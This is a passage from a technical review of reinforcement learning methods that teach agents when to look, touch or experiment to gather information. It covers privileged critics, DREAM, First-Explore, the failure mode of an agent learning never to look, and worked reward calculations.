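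Choosing where to touch helps a lot in recognising a digit but hardly at all in estimating its volume. In a fourth task, the agent had to find a wrench on a platform and estimate its position and angle. The handle feels the same along most of its length, so the agent had to find one end. The CrossQ version learned to sweep the platform in a circle until it hit the handle and then slide along it. Its final estimates were off by 1.9 centimetres and 13 degrees on average. The SAC version and random movement both did much worse, although neither CrossQ nor SAC was tuned for this task.

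The random agent also revealed a weakness in the benchmark used for an earlier method, the Haptic Attention Model. That benchmark, a set of four simulated blocks, was meant to demonstrate the model's ability to choose touches, but random touches reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on it after about 250,000 training steps. Each block could produce only 1,681 different readings, so an agent could memorise them all without learning to choose where to touch.

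Schneider and colleagues suspect that methods like PPO, which use each piece of experience only briefly, are unsuited to active perception. This claim seems too broad, since Malczyk and colleagues trained their quadrotor with a version of PPO. It may hold when the agent must also learn a difficult predictor, because training the predictor repeatedly on the same data helps.

To use APPLE, a builder has to choose in advance which property the agent should predict and supply the correct answer for every training episode. Both are easy for the mug. But, as in the digit task described earlier, the agent never has to judge whether a look is worthwhile, and Schneider and colleagues leave tasks with a goal beyond prediction to future work.

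#### Rewarding information in general

A general reward for information needs no such choice of property. Malczyk and colleagues added one to their best quadrotor, the one with a movable camera and a local map. At each step it was proportional to the number of cells in the whole corridor that the aircraft saw for the first time:

$$n_t = \lambda \times \big(\text{cells unknown at step } t-1 \text{ and known at step } t\big)$$

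Hu and colleagues object to rewards like this because they don't depend on the task. A person looking for a toy checks drawers, shelves and cabinets, but the unseen back of a shelf may score just as highly on a measure of information. They add that many such methods assume the robot can reach any viewpoint, whereas in a cluttered room some of the most informative views are physically hard to reach.

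As the objection predicts, the quadrotor saw more but did not reach its goal more often. With 30 obstacles, the reward raised the share of the corridor it saw from 43.4 to 63.4 percent, while its success rate went from 95.4 to 94.3 percent. Success also fell slightly with 10 and 20 obstacles. These differences may be noise, but there is no sign that the extra information helped. The test could not have shown much improvement, because the agent failed less than 5 percent of the time even without the reward. Seeing more would be useful if the aircraft also had to map the building, and Malczyk and colleagues do count it as a benefit.

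An extra reward for good views can help when the agent learns too little from the task reward alone. In SUGARL, this reward depends on how well a separate network predicts the agent's move from the views before and after it. If the network gives the true move a probability $p$, the reward is $-(1-p)$. The move is usually hard to predict from a view that doesn't show the agent's own character, so the sensory policy gets a lower reward for choosing such a view.

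With the largest window, this reward made almost no difference until Shang and Ryoo scaled it to the average reward per step in each game. SUGARL scored 0.421 without the reward, 0.423 with it unscaled, and 0.805 with it scaled. They took that average from agents that could see the whole screen, or from the highest possible score, and someone building an agent may have neither. They also found that a bonus for varied actions, which SAC includes by default, harms sensory policies. A SAC version of SUGARL scored 0.444 when the bonus was set automatically and 0.785 when it was small and fixed. A good sensory policy often keeps looking at the same place, and the bonus discourages this.

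However, SUGARL's reward would not suit the task of checking the mug for coffee, because it favors views that make the robot's own movements easy to guess, such as a view of its arm, rather than views into the mug. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge that their reward covers only the agent's own actions, and suggest including other objects in future.

### Teachers and critics with extra information

A builder can use privileged information during training without specifying how the agent should act. Malczyk and colleagues used a full map of the corridor to calculate rewards, and APPLE uses the correct answers to score predictions. Privileged information can do more harm when given to a teacher, whose actions the agent copies, or to a critic, which estimates how good each action is.

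Like the teacher that walked straight to the right door, a teacher that knows which mugs are full never demonstrates looking. The student has only the history $z$ of what it has seen, so the best it can do as an imitator is match the teacher's average behaviour over the states $s$ that fit this history:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid z) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid z)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

If the teacher never looks in any state, the sum for looking is zero, so the student never looks either. When the odds are even, the student tips half of the mugs it is unsure about into the dishwasher, and more demonstrations from the same teacher won't change this.

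Hu and colleagues observed a version of this failure. A simulated robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to find and pick up an object. They trained an expert that knew the object's position and then trained a student to copy it from camera images alone, a process called distillation. The student improved quickly but stopped improving at 80 percent success. The expert had always gone straight to the object, so the student learned to head for the centre of the workspace, and it failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view.

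#### Why a critic needs the history as well

Giving a critic the true state isn't safe, even though a critic doesn't demonstrate actions, as a simple example shows. A robot receives a reward of 1 for putting an empty mug in the dishwasher, −9 for spilling coffee, 0 for carrying any mug to the sink, and −0.1 for looking inside a mug. Half the mugs are empty. At this stage of training, the robot carries all unchecked mugs to the sink. After looking, it puts empty mugs in the dishwasher and carries full ones to the sink.

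| Action | Mug is empty | Mug is full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip it into the dishwasher | 1 | −9 | −4 |
| Carry it to the sink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, then decide | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Training should encourage looking. Many algorithms judge an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the policy usually does. They estimate this by taking the immediate reward, adding the critic's value for the next state and subtracting its value for the present one. Suppose the robot raises its camera, looks and lowers the camera again, all as one action. The mug and the robot end up as they were, so a critic that receives only the state $s$ gives the same value before and after. Without discounting, the estimated advantage is

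$$-0.1 + V(s) - V(s) = -0.1$$

This is true whether the mug is full or empty, and no matter how much coffee the look would have saved. A look changes the robot's belief about the mug, but the critic's input doesn't include that belief, so the critic's value estimate reflects only the penalty for looking.

If the critic also receives the history, it can learn that an empty mug is worth 0 before the robot looks, when the robot would take the mug to the sink, and 1 afterwards. The estimated advantage of looking is then $-0.1 + 1 - 0 = 0.9$ for an empty mug and $-0.1$ for a full one, which gives the correct average of 0.4.

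A critic that receives only the state doesn't always cause this error. Some algorithms learn from the reward that actually follows and use the critic only for comparison, so the benefit of looking shows up in the reward. The danger is greatest for measurements that leave no physical trace. The error shrinks if the robot can act while its camera is still raised, because the critic can then detect from the camera's position that the robot has looked.

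#### How AAWR trains a policy

Hu and colleagues give their critic both the state and the history. Their method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR), is a form of imitation that gives better actions more weight. It starts from recorded demonstrations, which can be poor ones, and may add the robot's own attempts later. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(A(s,z,a)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid z)\Big]$$

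The policy $\pi$ receives only $z$, which is the history or, in practice, a short summary of it. The advantage $A$ comes from the critic, which also receives the hidden state $s$ or readings from extra sensors. The exponential gives large weights to actions that turned out better than usual and small weights to actions that turned out worse, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. After training, the builder removes the extra sensors and keeps only the policy.

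AAWR avoids the problem with the fully informed teacher because its critic evaluates the policy that must act without the extra information. Looking helps that policy, so looking can have a positive advantage even though the critic is given the object's location.

Hu and colleagues compare AAWR with a symmetric version, whose critic receives only the history. They prove that the two generally lead to different policies, because averaging the advantages and then taking the exponential is not the same as taking the exponential first. They conclude that the symmetric version has the wrong objective. The mug example suggests that this difference can also count against AAWR. With $\beta = 1$, AAWR gives looking an average weight of 1.68, tipping the mug 1.36 and carrying it to the sink 1. Tipping gets more weight than the sink even though it loses 4 points on average, because the occasions when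 the mug happened to be empty count heavily and the spills count for almost nothing. With $\beta = 10$, the weight for tipping falls to 0.76 and the weight for looking stays slightly above 1. Small values of $\beta$ are therefore risky when a gamble often succeeds but sometimes ends badly.

The paper's other argument for AAWR is stronger. A critic without the extra information has to learn its values from an incomplete memory, and the paper shows that the usual learning method then gives wrong values. A critic given both the state and the history has all the information it needs to learn the correct ones.

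#### What AAWR achieved

Hu and colleagues tested AAWR on eight tasks, three in simulation and five on real robots.

| Task | Robot | The policy receives | The critic also receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a barely visible marble | Simulated Koch arm | Side camera | Object's position |
| Pick up a fully visible object | Simulated xArm | Side camera | Object's position |
| Find an object and pick it up | Simulated Koch arm | Wrist camera | Object's position |
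| Pick up a sweet without seeing it | Real Koch arm | Joint positions, sweet's starting position | Sweet's current position |
| Find a toy pineapple on a bookshelf | Real Franka arm | Wrist camera, joint positions | Outline of the toy in the image |
| Find a toy duck on a bookshelf | Real Franka arm | Same | Same |
| Search a bookshelf and a cabinet | Real Franka arm | Same | Same |
| Search two bookshelves and a cabinet | Real Franka arm | Same | Same |

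On the third task, distillation stopped at 80 percent, while AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached 100 percent. The robot received a reward only for success and started from 100 imperfect demonstrations, so this is good evidence that a well-informed critic can help an agent discover on its own how to look for information. AAWR needed 900,000 further steps of practice in simulation.

On the first two tasks, AAWR did two to three times as well as the symmetric version and plain imitation, even though one of those tasks puts the object in plain sight. Some of its advantage therefore doesn't come from looking. Hu and colleagues suggest that the symmetric critic has to learn to find the object in the image, while AAWR's critic is given its position. Because a privileged critic can raise the success rate in this way, a builder should still check whether the agent has learned to look.

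In the blind task, the robot has to feel whether its gripper has closed on the sweet. The robot trained with AAWR picked it up in 89 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent for the symmetric version after the same training and 41 percent for imitation. When the sweet slipped out, the AAWR robot often went back and tried again.

In the four search tasks, the trained policy only had to find the toy. A general-purpose robot model called π0 then took over and tried to grasp it. The search score gives equal weight to getting the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view. The table shows the search score followed by the percentage of successful grasps.

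| Where the toy was | AAWR | Symmetric version | Imitation | Fixed sweep of every hiding place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf (pineapple) | 92 / 44 | 80 / 0 | 30 / 20 | 64 / 44 |
| Bookshelf (duck) | 81 / 44 | 63 / 17 | 48 / 17 | 96 / 22 |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 78 / 40 | 52 / 10 | 28 / 15 | 53 / 45 |
| Two bookshelves and cabinet | 73 / 50 | 33 / 40 | 32 / 15 | 78 / 30 |

AAWR beat both learned alternatives on every task. Its advantage over the hand-written sweep was mainly speed: it took 27 to 46 steps on average, while the sweep took 105 to 297. The sweep had a higher search score on two tasks and more successful grasps on another. The grasp rates are uncertain by more than ten points either way because there were few trials. For a robot that always searches the same furniture, a fixed sweep would be a reasonable choice when speed doesn't matter, and it needs no training.

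These four tasks provide less evidence than the simulated one about whether an agent can learn to look from the task's reward alone. An object detector labelled the recorded images, and the robot received a reward for having the toy large and well placed in view. The robot also learned entirely from demonstrations. Their quality mattered a great deal. On the hardest task, AAWR's search score was 55 with 195 demonstrations from four operators of mixed ability, and 73 with 50 from a single expert.

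### Learning from people who have to look

Hu and colleagues are doubtful about imitation because good demonstrations of looking are hard to collect. An operator who can see the whole room is also a privileged teacher. They have no reason to search the room with the robot's camera, so they have to act unnaturally to demonstrate a search.

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Act, Sense, Act*, dealt with this by taking away the operator's advantage. Before each demonstration, one person rearranged the scene out of the operator's sight. The operator then put on a headset that showed only the view from the robot's head camera and moved the robot's head by moving their own. They had to look for the object because they didn't know where it was.

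Li and colleagues also used head-camera recordings of people cooking and repairing bicycles, which include many examples of everyday looking, such as turning round to find something or opening a drawer to see what is inside. The recordings gave the position of the head and hands, so the model learned from head movements rather than from where the eyes were pointing. To make human and robot movements comparable, they described every movement relative to the starting position of the head and reduced each hand to a single number for how far it was open.

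The resulting model, CoMe-VLA, receives the current image, five images from the previous five seconds, and a record of its own movements. An extra output estimates whether the search has succeeded. When it has, the system replaces the instruction to search with an instruction to act. The model was tested on a wheeled humanoid robot with five tasks, which included finding a croissant to the left or right of its view, opening a cabinet to find a bottle, and lifting bowls to find a cylinder. It succeeded in 83.3 percent of trials, compared with 16.7 percent for the best of four other methods.

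Some of those other methods only seemed to search. Two tended to turn the robot's head the same way every time and succeeded when the object happened to be in that direction. Another found the croissant fairly quickly by moving at random, but often failed to stop when it came into view.

The comparison between versions of CoMe-VLA is more informative, because the model stays the same and only the data change.

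| Human samples | Robot samples per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 42.7% |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 72.0% |
| 800,000 | 400,000 | 87.3% |
| 800,000 | 100,000 | 83.3% |

Training on the full set of human recordings, about 22 hours, doubled the success rate. It also let Li and colleagues cut the robot data for each task to less than an hour with little loss in performance. The robot learns hand movements and the order of steps from the recordings, as well as where to look, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from head movements. Removing the robot's memory had a similarly large effect, lowering success from 83.3 to 40.7 percent. This is expected, because without memory the robot can't keep track of which side it has already searched.

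The robot learns by imitation, without any reward, so it can't learn whether a look was worth taking. It reproduces the operators' habits, some of which were fixed in advance. In the bowl task, for example, they always lifted the right bowl first, and lifted the left one only if the cylinder wasn't under the right. In another task, where the robot has to put a ring on a peg, the operators pulled the peg closer only when it was too far away to see well. These two tasks come closest to teaching the robot to seek a further observation only when it needs one, because in some demonstrations the operator didn't seek one.

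## Why training can settle on never looking

Training may produce an agent that never looks, even when the task rewards looking and the agent has enough memory to benefit from it. One cause is that looking earns reward only if the agent can use what it sees, which it cannot learn to do without looking. The quadrotor and touch agents in the previous section largely avoided this problem because a good observation improved their reward almost at once.

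### Two doors and a sign

Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors. The correct door gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and the correct door changes at random between episodes. A sign round the corner shows which door is correct, but going to read it reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that guesses earns 0.5 on average, while one that reads the sign and follows it earns 0.9.

A new agent doesn't know what the sign means. If it reads the sign and then ignores it, it earns $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, which is less than it would earn by guessing without reading it. Training therefore makes it read the sign less often. If the agent opens the right door with probability $q$ after reading the sign, reading earns more than guessing only when $q - 0.1 > 0.5$. So training starts to encourage reading only once the agent chooses correctly more than 60 percent of the time after reading the sign.

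Whether it gets that far depends on how often it looks in the meantime. If it reads the sign with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$J = 0.5 + p\,(q - 0.6)$$

The slope of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $q - 0.6$, which is negative at first, so training pushes $p$ down. The slope with respect to $q$ is $p$, so an agent that rarely looks is slow to learn what the sign means.

Suppose training changes $p$ and $q$ in proportion to these slopes, but changes $q$ more slowly by a factor of $k$ because the sign is hard to interpret. Then $p^2 - k(q - 0.6)^2$ stays constant during training. Starting from $q = 0.5$, the agent passes the 60 percent mark only if its initial probability of looking is above $0.1\sqrt{k}$. This threshold is 10 percent if the agent learns to look and to use the sign equally fast, and 50 percent if it learns to use the sign 25 times more slowly. The threshold is proportional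 to the penalty for looking, so with a penalty of 0.02 it would be a fifth as high.

Real training is noisier than this, and most policies keep some chance of taking every action, so an agent that starts below the threshold may eventually recover. Recovery takes longer the less often the agent looks. Language-model agents can get stuck in a similar way, which is known as information self-locking.

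### Learning to use information before finding it

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in learning to explore. Its agent gets one episode to explore a new environment, such as an unfamiliar kitchen, and is scored only on the tasks it performs there in later episodes. A robot chef has no reason to find the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. The paper's method, DREAM, is designed to avoid this problem.

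The standard method for such problems is RL² ("RL squared"), which trains a single recurrent policy to maximise total reward and lets it keep its memory from one episode to the next. Liu and colleagues show with a small example how this can fail even when exploring loses no reward. The agent picks one of eight actions while exploring and one afterwards. Only one action reveals which problem the agent faces during exploration, and each problem has a single rewarded action.

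The agent has to learn the right answer to each problem separately, even after revealing it, so for a long time it estimates that revealing the problem is worth little. During that time, it reveals the problem only when the algorithm picks an action at random. If the algorithm does so a tenth of the time, the agent reveals the problem about once in 80 episodes and gets very little practice at using the revealed information.

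DREAM avoids this by training exploration and exploitation (using what exploration found) with separate objectives. It relies on a label that identifies each training problem, such as a number for each kitchen:

1. An encoder turns the label $\mu$ into a short code $z$.
2. The exploitation policy receives $z$ and learns to do the task without having to explore. Training maximises $\mathbb{E}[V(z;\mu)] - \lambda I(z;\mu)$, where $V$ is the policy's return and $I$ is the information that the code contains about the label. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, removes facts the policy doesn't need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls.
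3. A decoder $q_\omega$ learns to predict $z$ from what the agent has seen while exploring, written $\tau$. The exploration policy earns a reward at each step for improving this prediction, minus a small penalty $c$ for taking time:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \frac{q_\omega(z \mid \tau_{t+1})}{q_\omega(z \mid \tau_t)}\right] - c$$

4. After training there are no labels. The agent explores, the decoder predicts $z$, and the exploitation policy acts on the prediction.

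In the two-door task, the label would identify the right door, so the exploitation policy could learn to open it without ever reading the sign. The exploration policy would earn a reward for reading the sign as soon as the decoder could tell the sign's two versions apart, however badly the agent was choosing doors, so the 60 percent mark would no longer matter.

The exploitation policy resembles the privileged teacher described earlier, but DREAM also trains a separate policy to find what that teacher already knew.

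#### How much faster it learns

Liu and colleagues extend the small example to episodes of $H$ steps, in which only one full sequence of actions reveals the problem. They prove that the number of samples DREAM needs to find the best way to explore grows no faster than $|A|^H \log |A|^H$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For RL², the number grows at least as fast as $|A|^{2H}\,|M| \log |A|^H$, where $|M|$ is the number of problems. Ignoring constants, RL² needs at least $|A|^H |M|$ times as many samples. With eight actions, that is 64 times as many for one-step episodes with eight problems, and about 262,000 times as many for three-step episodes with 512 problems.

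The difference arises because RL² must encounter the revealing sequence together with the matching rewarded sequence for every problem, while DREAM's decoder learns from the revealing sequence whatever the agent does next. The proof assumes that the agent acts entirely at random throughout training, so it doesn't account for how the agent increasingly avoids looking. In simulations where the agent acted at random less often, DREAM learned faster and RL² learned more slowly.

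#### What the agents did

| Task | What exploring can reveal | DREAM | Methods trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | Where four coloured buses go | Rides three and infers the fourth | Walk to the goal |
| Map | The same, from a single map | Reads the map | Walk to the goal |
| Cooking | Which ingredient is in each fridge | Checks every fridge | Check rarely or only sometimes |
| 3D room | A colour on a sign behind a barrier | Reads the sign | Avoid every object |

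In the 3D room, the agent earns 1 for collecting the right object and −1 for a wrong one. If it knows which shape to collect but has to guess among three equally likely colours, it loses a third of a point on average, so without the sign it does best by avoiding every object and scoring zero. After reading the sign, it has to choose correctly more than half the time to beat that score, which the other methods never did.

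The label alone doesn't solve the problem. IMPORT, another method in the comparison, also uses the label during training but learns exploration from the final return. It solved the cooking task only when it had the label.

Ignoring the rewards from exploration episodes doesn't reliably solve the problem either. E-RL², a variant of RL², ignores these rewards, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) states that this mostly prevents a collapse into greedy behaviour. In the cooking task, however, E-RL² checked the fridges only sometimes, and its returns were 3.8 times lower than DREAM's. Ignoring the rewards removes any penalty for looking, but the agent still can't tell which looks are useful until it can act on what it finds.

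Liu and colleagues also tested DREAM without the penalty on unnecessary information. On a version of the bus task with extra buses that never helped, the agent rode those too and ran out of steps. They designed or adapted all these tasks to require distinct exploration, and they ran each method only three times. Still, the difference in behaviour is large, and their explanation accounts for it.

### When exploring means giving up reward

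Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, studied a harder case, in which rewards lost while exploring count towards the total. They argue that methods such as RL² fail when two conditions hold:

- Getting the highest total reward requires exploring actions that give up some immediate reward.
- Those actions pay off only if the agent then uses what it learned reliably enough.

The two-door task meets both conditions, because a look costs 0.1 and pays off only above 60 percent accuracy.

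Their method, First-Explore, trains an explore policy and an exploit policy, which share most of one transformer. After each exploring episode, the exploit policy plays an episode using everything the explore policy has seen so far. If that exploit episode scores at least as high as the best so far, training makes the exploit policy more likely to act that way again. If it scores higher, training also reinforces the exploring episode before it. A poor exploit episode therefore doesn't train the agent to stop exploring, whereas under RL² it would.

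Once both policies are trained, the builder tries different numbers of exploring episodes, has the agent exploit for the rest, and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward. Exploring still sacrifices some reward, but that loss doesn't affect the agent until it can use what it finds.

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with RL², with VariBAD, which acts on a learned belief, and with HyperX, which adds a bonus for visiting new states and reduces it to zero during training. The scores are average total rewards.

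| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, sure reward of 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandits, sure reward of 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

A bandit is a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown average rewards. Here there are ten arms, and the agent gets 100 pulls. One arm always gives a sure reward. The others average zero across bandits, but the best of them usually gives much more than the sure reward. When the sure reward was 0.5, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only that arm and earned exactly 50. When Norman and Clune reduced the sure reward to 0, RL² earned more than twice as much in total. An agent could have used the same strategy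 when the sure reward was 0.5, so that reward must have kept RL² from learning it.

In the treasure rooms, the agent moves around a dark grid for ten episodes without seeing the objects in advance. In the harder version, an object it hasn't visited before is worth −1 on average. One object in three is worth returning to, and those are worth 1 on average, so visiting an unknown object pays only if

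$$-1 + \frac{n}{3} > 0$$

where $n$ is the number of later episodes in which the agent successfully goes back to a good one. It therefore needs more than three successful returns out of a possible nine. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. In a milder version, exploring paid off after more than one return, but the three baselines still scored between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. Making every object worth at least 0 removed the sacrifice, and all three baselines then moved around and scored well.

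The ray maze adds walls and simulated distance sensors. The agent can see three possible goals but can't tell which are good. Each has a 30 percent chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot in every run. No agent can average more than 0.64, so First-Explore's average of 0.47 is a good result.

The changes within each baseline are stronger evidence than the gaps between methods. First-Explore uses a different training procedure and scored highest even on the versions without a sacrifice, so the sacrifice doesn't explain all of its lead. It also trained for longer in the treasure rooms and the maze, although the baselines had stopped improving. In the treasure rooms, running HyperX for ten times as long gave the same result.

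### Where each remedy may fail

DREAM needs training problems that a builder can label and that come up often enough for the agent to learn what each label means. The labels can be imperfect, since giving each problem three different labels did not change DREAM's final performance on the map task. Norman and Clune object that DREAM may perform poorly when every training environment is unique, because the exploitation policy gets no information from a label it has not seen before.

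Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's separate objectives lead to the best possible return if the agent can recover from anything it does while exploring and its exploration episode is long enough to reveal everything relevant. More exploration episodes can remove the need for the first condition if the environment resets before each one, but a real kitchen doesn't reset after a robot spills coffee in it.

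First-Explore needs no labels, but its explore policy still learns from how well the exploit policy does, so early progress depends on some lucky successes. It also scores each exploring episode only by the exploit episode that follows. Norman and Clune point out that the best exploration for one day may not be the best start to four days. Someone who walks in a spiral on the first day has to cross the same ground again on the next, which they could avoid by covering a quarter of the area each day.

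A more serious problem is that the explorer has no reason to avoid penalties. Norman and Clune warn that a chef robot trying out a recipe in a real home might damage the kitchen or hurt someone. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explorer's objective but didn't test one.

Both methods explore in some episodes and exploit in others. The household robot has to look into a mug and deal with it in the same episode, and the next mug may be different. A builder might instead remove the penalty for looking at first, then restore it once the robot reliably uses what it sees. The two-door formula supports this, because without the penalty the slope for $p$ starts at zero instead of below it. This only works if the robot happens to look often enough while there is no penalty, so the builder may also have to force some looks.

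### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Independent replications of DREAM and First-Explore are hard to find. The exploration failure they address is better supported than their solutions to it, because both papers found that VariBAD and forms of RL² fail to explore, and they used different tasks and separate code.

The main challenge comes from Rentschler and Roberts (2025), who argue in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that an agent trained only to maximise reward will learn to explore, without a separate objective, if tasks repeat and it has enough memory. They trained a transformer on three-armed bandits and on small grids with a hidden goal and holes to avoid. On a scale where random action scores 0 and full knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70 on the bandits and 0.67 on the grids. When each task lasted only one episode on average, both scores fell to about zero.

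These results are compatible with the circular dependence, because the training data came from agents that chose every action uniformly at random. The learner therefore kept receiving data on what exploring revealed, even if it placed little value on exploring. In the two-door task, this would be like holding $p$ at one half until the agent had learned to read the sign. The tasks also had no guaranteed reward that a new agent would have to forgo in order to explore. In some trials, an agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

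This suggests that a practical remedy is to train the agent partly on episodes where something other than its own policy decides whether it looks. Random actions would work for a sign one step away, but would almost never complete a 20-step detour.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for some of the failures. The researchers trained language models on five-armed bandits and measured how often each model permanently stopped choosing the best arm. The models below have 7 billion parameters, and the last column covers episodes in which the model never chose the best arm from pull 150 through the final pull, 300.

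| Model | Average reward | Pulls of the arm that looks best so far | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 92% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match an expert algorithm | 1.05 | 97% | 9.4% |

Training raised the average reward but also made the models greedier. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which greedy moves far outnumber useful exploratory ones, and to the difficulty of working out which moves led to later rewards. The model trained to match the expert received a reward for each matching choice, so delayed rewards can't explain its greediness. The expert mostly picks the arm that looks best late in an episode, and the model may have learned that shortcut.

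The abandonment rates come from only 64 episodes, so 4.7 percent is three episodes and 9.4 percent is six. The expert algorithm also abandoned the best arm in three episodes. Unlike RL² with the sure arm, these models did not stop exploring altogether, but a builder who looked only at average reward would have missed the change.

Training across several attempts at a task can also increase exploration without separate policies. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports higher success rates than standard reinforcement learning, by 11 percentage points on *Sokoban*, 14 on *Minesweeper* and 19 on an online shopping task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) reports preliminary tests that set aside an agent's first two attempts for exploration, in which encouraging exploration helped on the more complex dataset. Neither result shows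 what happens when exploring first means giving up a sure reward.

### Reading the training curves

Total reward alone seldom shows why an agent has stopped looking. A builder should also record how often the agent looks and how well it chooses after being forced to look. A critic that receives only the state can also make an agent look less, so this cause is worth ruling out first.

| Cause | What the curves show | What to try |
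|---|---|---|
| Circular dependence | Looking declines early and reward levels off near what guessing earns. Choices after forced looks are poor at first but improve with practice. | Make looking free, then restore the price. The agent keeps looking. |
| Weak memory | Choices stay poor even after many forced looks, and get worse as the delay after a look grows. | Keep the sign visible until the agent chooses, or enlarge its memory. Choices improve. |
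| Short horizon | Choices after forced looks are good, but the agent stops looking when the builder stops forcing it. | Raise the discount factor or shorten the delay before the reward. Looking returns. |
| Price too high | The same as for a short horizon. | Lower the price. Looking returns, but stops when the old price does. |

In the two-door task, an agent that has learned to follow the sign gains a net 0.4 by reading it when the penalty for reading is 0.1, so it should keep reading it after the builder restores that penalty. If the penalty were 0.6, the agent would lose 0.1 by reading, so it should stop.

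A builder should run these checks on the actual task, because an agent can pass a bandit test with a memory or horizon that is too short for that task. In Rentschler and Roberts's ablations, reducing the transformer's memory from 1,024 to 256 tokens cut its score on the grids from 0.67 to 0.12 but did not hurt performance on the bandits, where episodes are much shorter. Training it to value only the current episode cut the grid score to 0.41 and made little difference on the bandits.

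A rising reward curve can also be mistaken for steady learning. HyperX's reward in the treasure rooms climbed throughout training because the agent walked into fewer traps. As its bonus for visiting new places shrank, the agent learned to stay still.

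## Learning to run low-stakes experiments

A robot can tell whether a mug is full by looking into it, but nobody can tell by looking whether two chemicals will explode when they mix. Someone has to mix them and see. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent should do this in a controlled environment first. Three properties make such a trial low-stakes:

- The agent can accept the worst harm the trial could do, whatever the hidden fact turns out to be.
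- The agent can undo the effects, or can at least still do everything afterwards that it could do before.
- The result carries over to the real action.

Mixing one gram behind a blast shield has the first two properties, but the third is less certain. A small flask loses heat through its walls more quickly than a large tank does, so a mixture that remains stable in the flask may still explode in the tank.

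### When a small test pays

Suppose a full-scale reaction pays 10 if the mixture is safe and costs 1,000 if it is explosive, and one mixture in ten is explosive. Running the reaction straight away is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 1000 = -91$$

on average, while leaving the chemicals alone is worth 0. A small test costs 1, plus another 5 whenever the mixture is explosive, because the flask breaks. If the test never misses an explosive mixture, the agent runs the full reaction only when it is safe, and testing is worth

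$$0.9 \times 10 - 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 7.5$$

If the test misses a fraction $m$ of explosive mixtures, this falls to $7.5 - 100m$, which reaches zero when $m$ is 7.5 percent. A test that catches 92 percent of explosive mixtures is therefore slightly worse than doing nothing. False alarms matter much less, since wrongly rejecting 1 percent of safe mixtures loses 0.09, while missing 1 percent of explosive ones loses 1.

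Repeating a poor test can make it worthwhile. With a test that misses 20 percent of explosive mixtures, testing once and then acting on the result is worth −12.5. If the misses are independent and the agent tests again after each pass, two tests are worth 2.48, three 4.76 and four 4.49, so it should stop at three. But if the test misses a mixture because the flask loses heat too fast, every repeat will miss it too, and the agent would need a better-insulated flask.

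The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of the danger. A perfect test is the best choice when the chance of an explosion is between about 0.1 and 60 percent. The agent does better by running the reaction without testing below that range, and by abstaining above it. An agent that wrongly estimated the chance at 0.05 percent would skip the test and lose 91 on average.

### Learning to experiment from hidden rules

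An agent can learn to experiment by training on many tasks with different hidden rules. For example, if the explosive mixture changes from task to task, the agent has to test mixtures each time and remember the result.

As with the two doors and the sign, testing is worthwhile only if the agent acts on the result often enough. Suppose the test is perfect and the agent has learned to run the reaction after every pass, but still runs it after some failed tests. Testing beats abstaining only if the agent ignores fewer than 7.5 percent of failed tests. A builder could make the early stages easier by reducing the simulated loss from an explosion to 50. Running the reaction without testing would then be worth 4, and testing would beat it once the agent ignored fewer than 70 percent of failed tests. The builder would have to restore the full loss later, or the agent would learn to treat explosions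 as a minor loss.

#### Poking blocks

In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) trained agents on two simulated tasks that the agents could not solve by looking. In the first, the agent had to identify the heaviest of four blocks, which were the same size and whose masses changed at random between episodes. At each step, the agent could push one block upwards or give its answer. It received a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative one for a wrong answer or for running out of time.

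The agents learned to experiment as much as the task required. When one block was usually much heavier than the rest, they tended to answer as soon as they found a heavy one. When the masses were closer, they strongly preferred to poke all four blocks before answering. A single agent also took longer when the two heaviest blocks were nearly equal in mass.

To test whether the choice of pokes mattered, Denil and colleagues replaced each of the agent's pokes with a random one but let the agent decide when to stop and what to answer. Episodes lasted about as long as before, but the answers became less accurate.

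The second task was to count the separate pieces in a tower of five blocks, some of which were invisibly joined. The agent had to knock the tower down and watch how it fell. Agents solved this almost perfectly. In one test, the researchers let an agent act up to ten times as often as it had in training. It took many more steps per episode but waited for about the same amount of simulated time across most of that range, so it had learned to wait for an informative result rather than to count steps.

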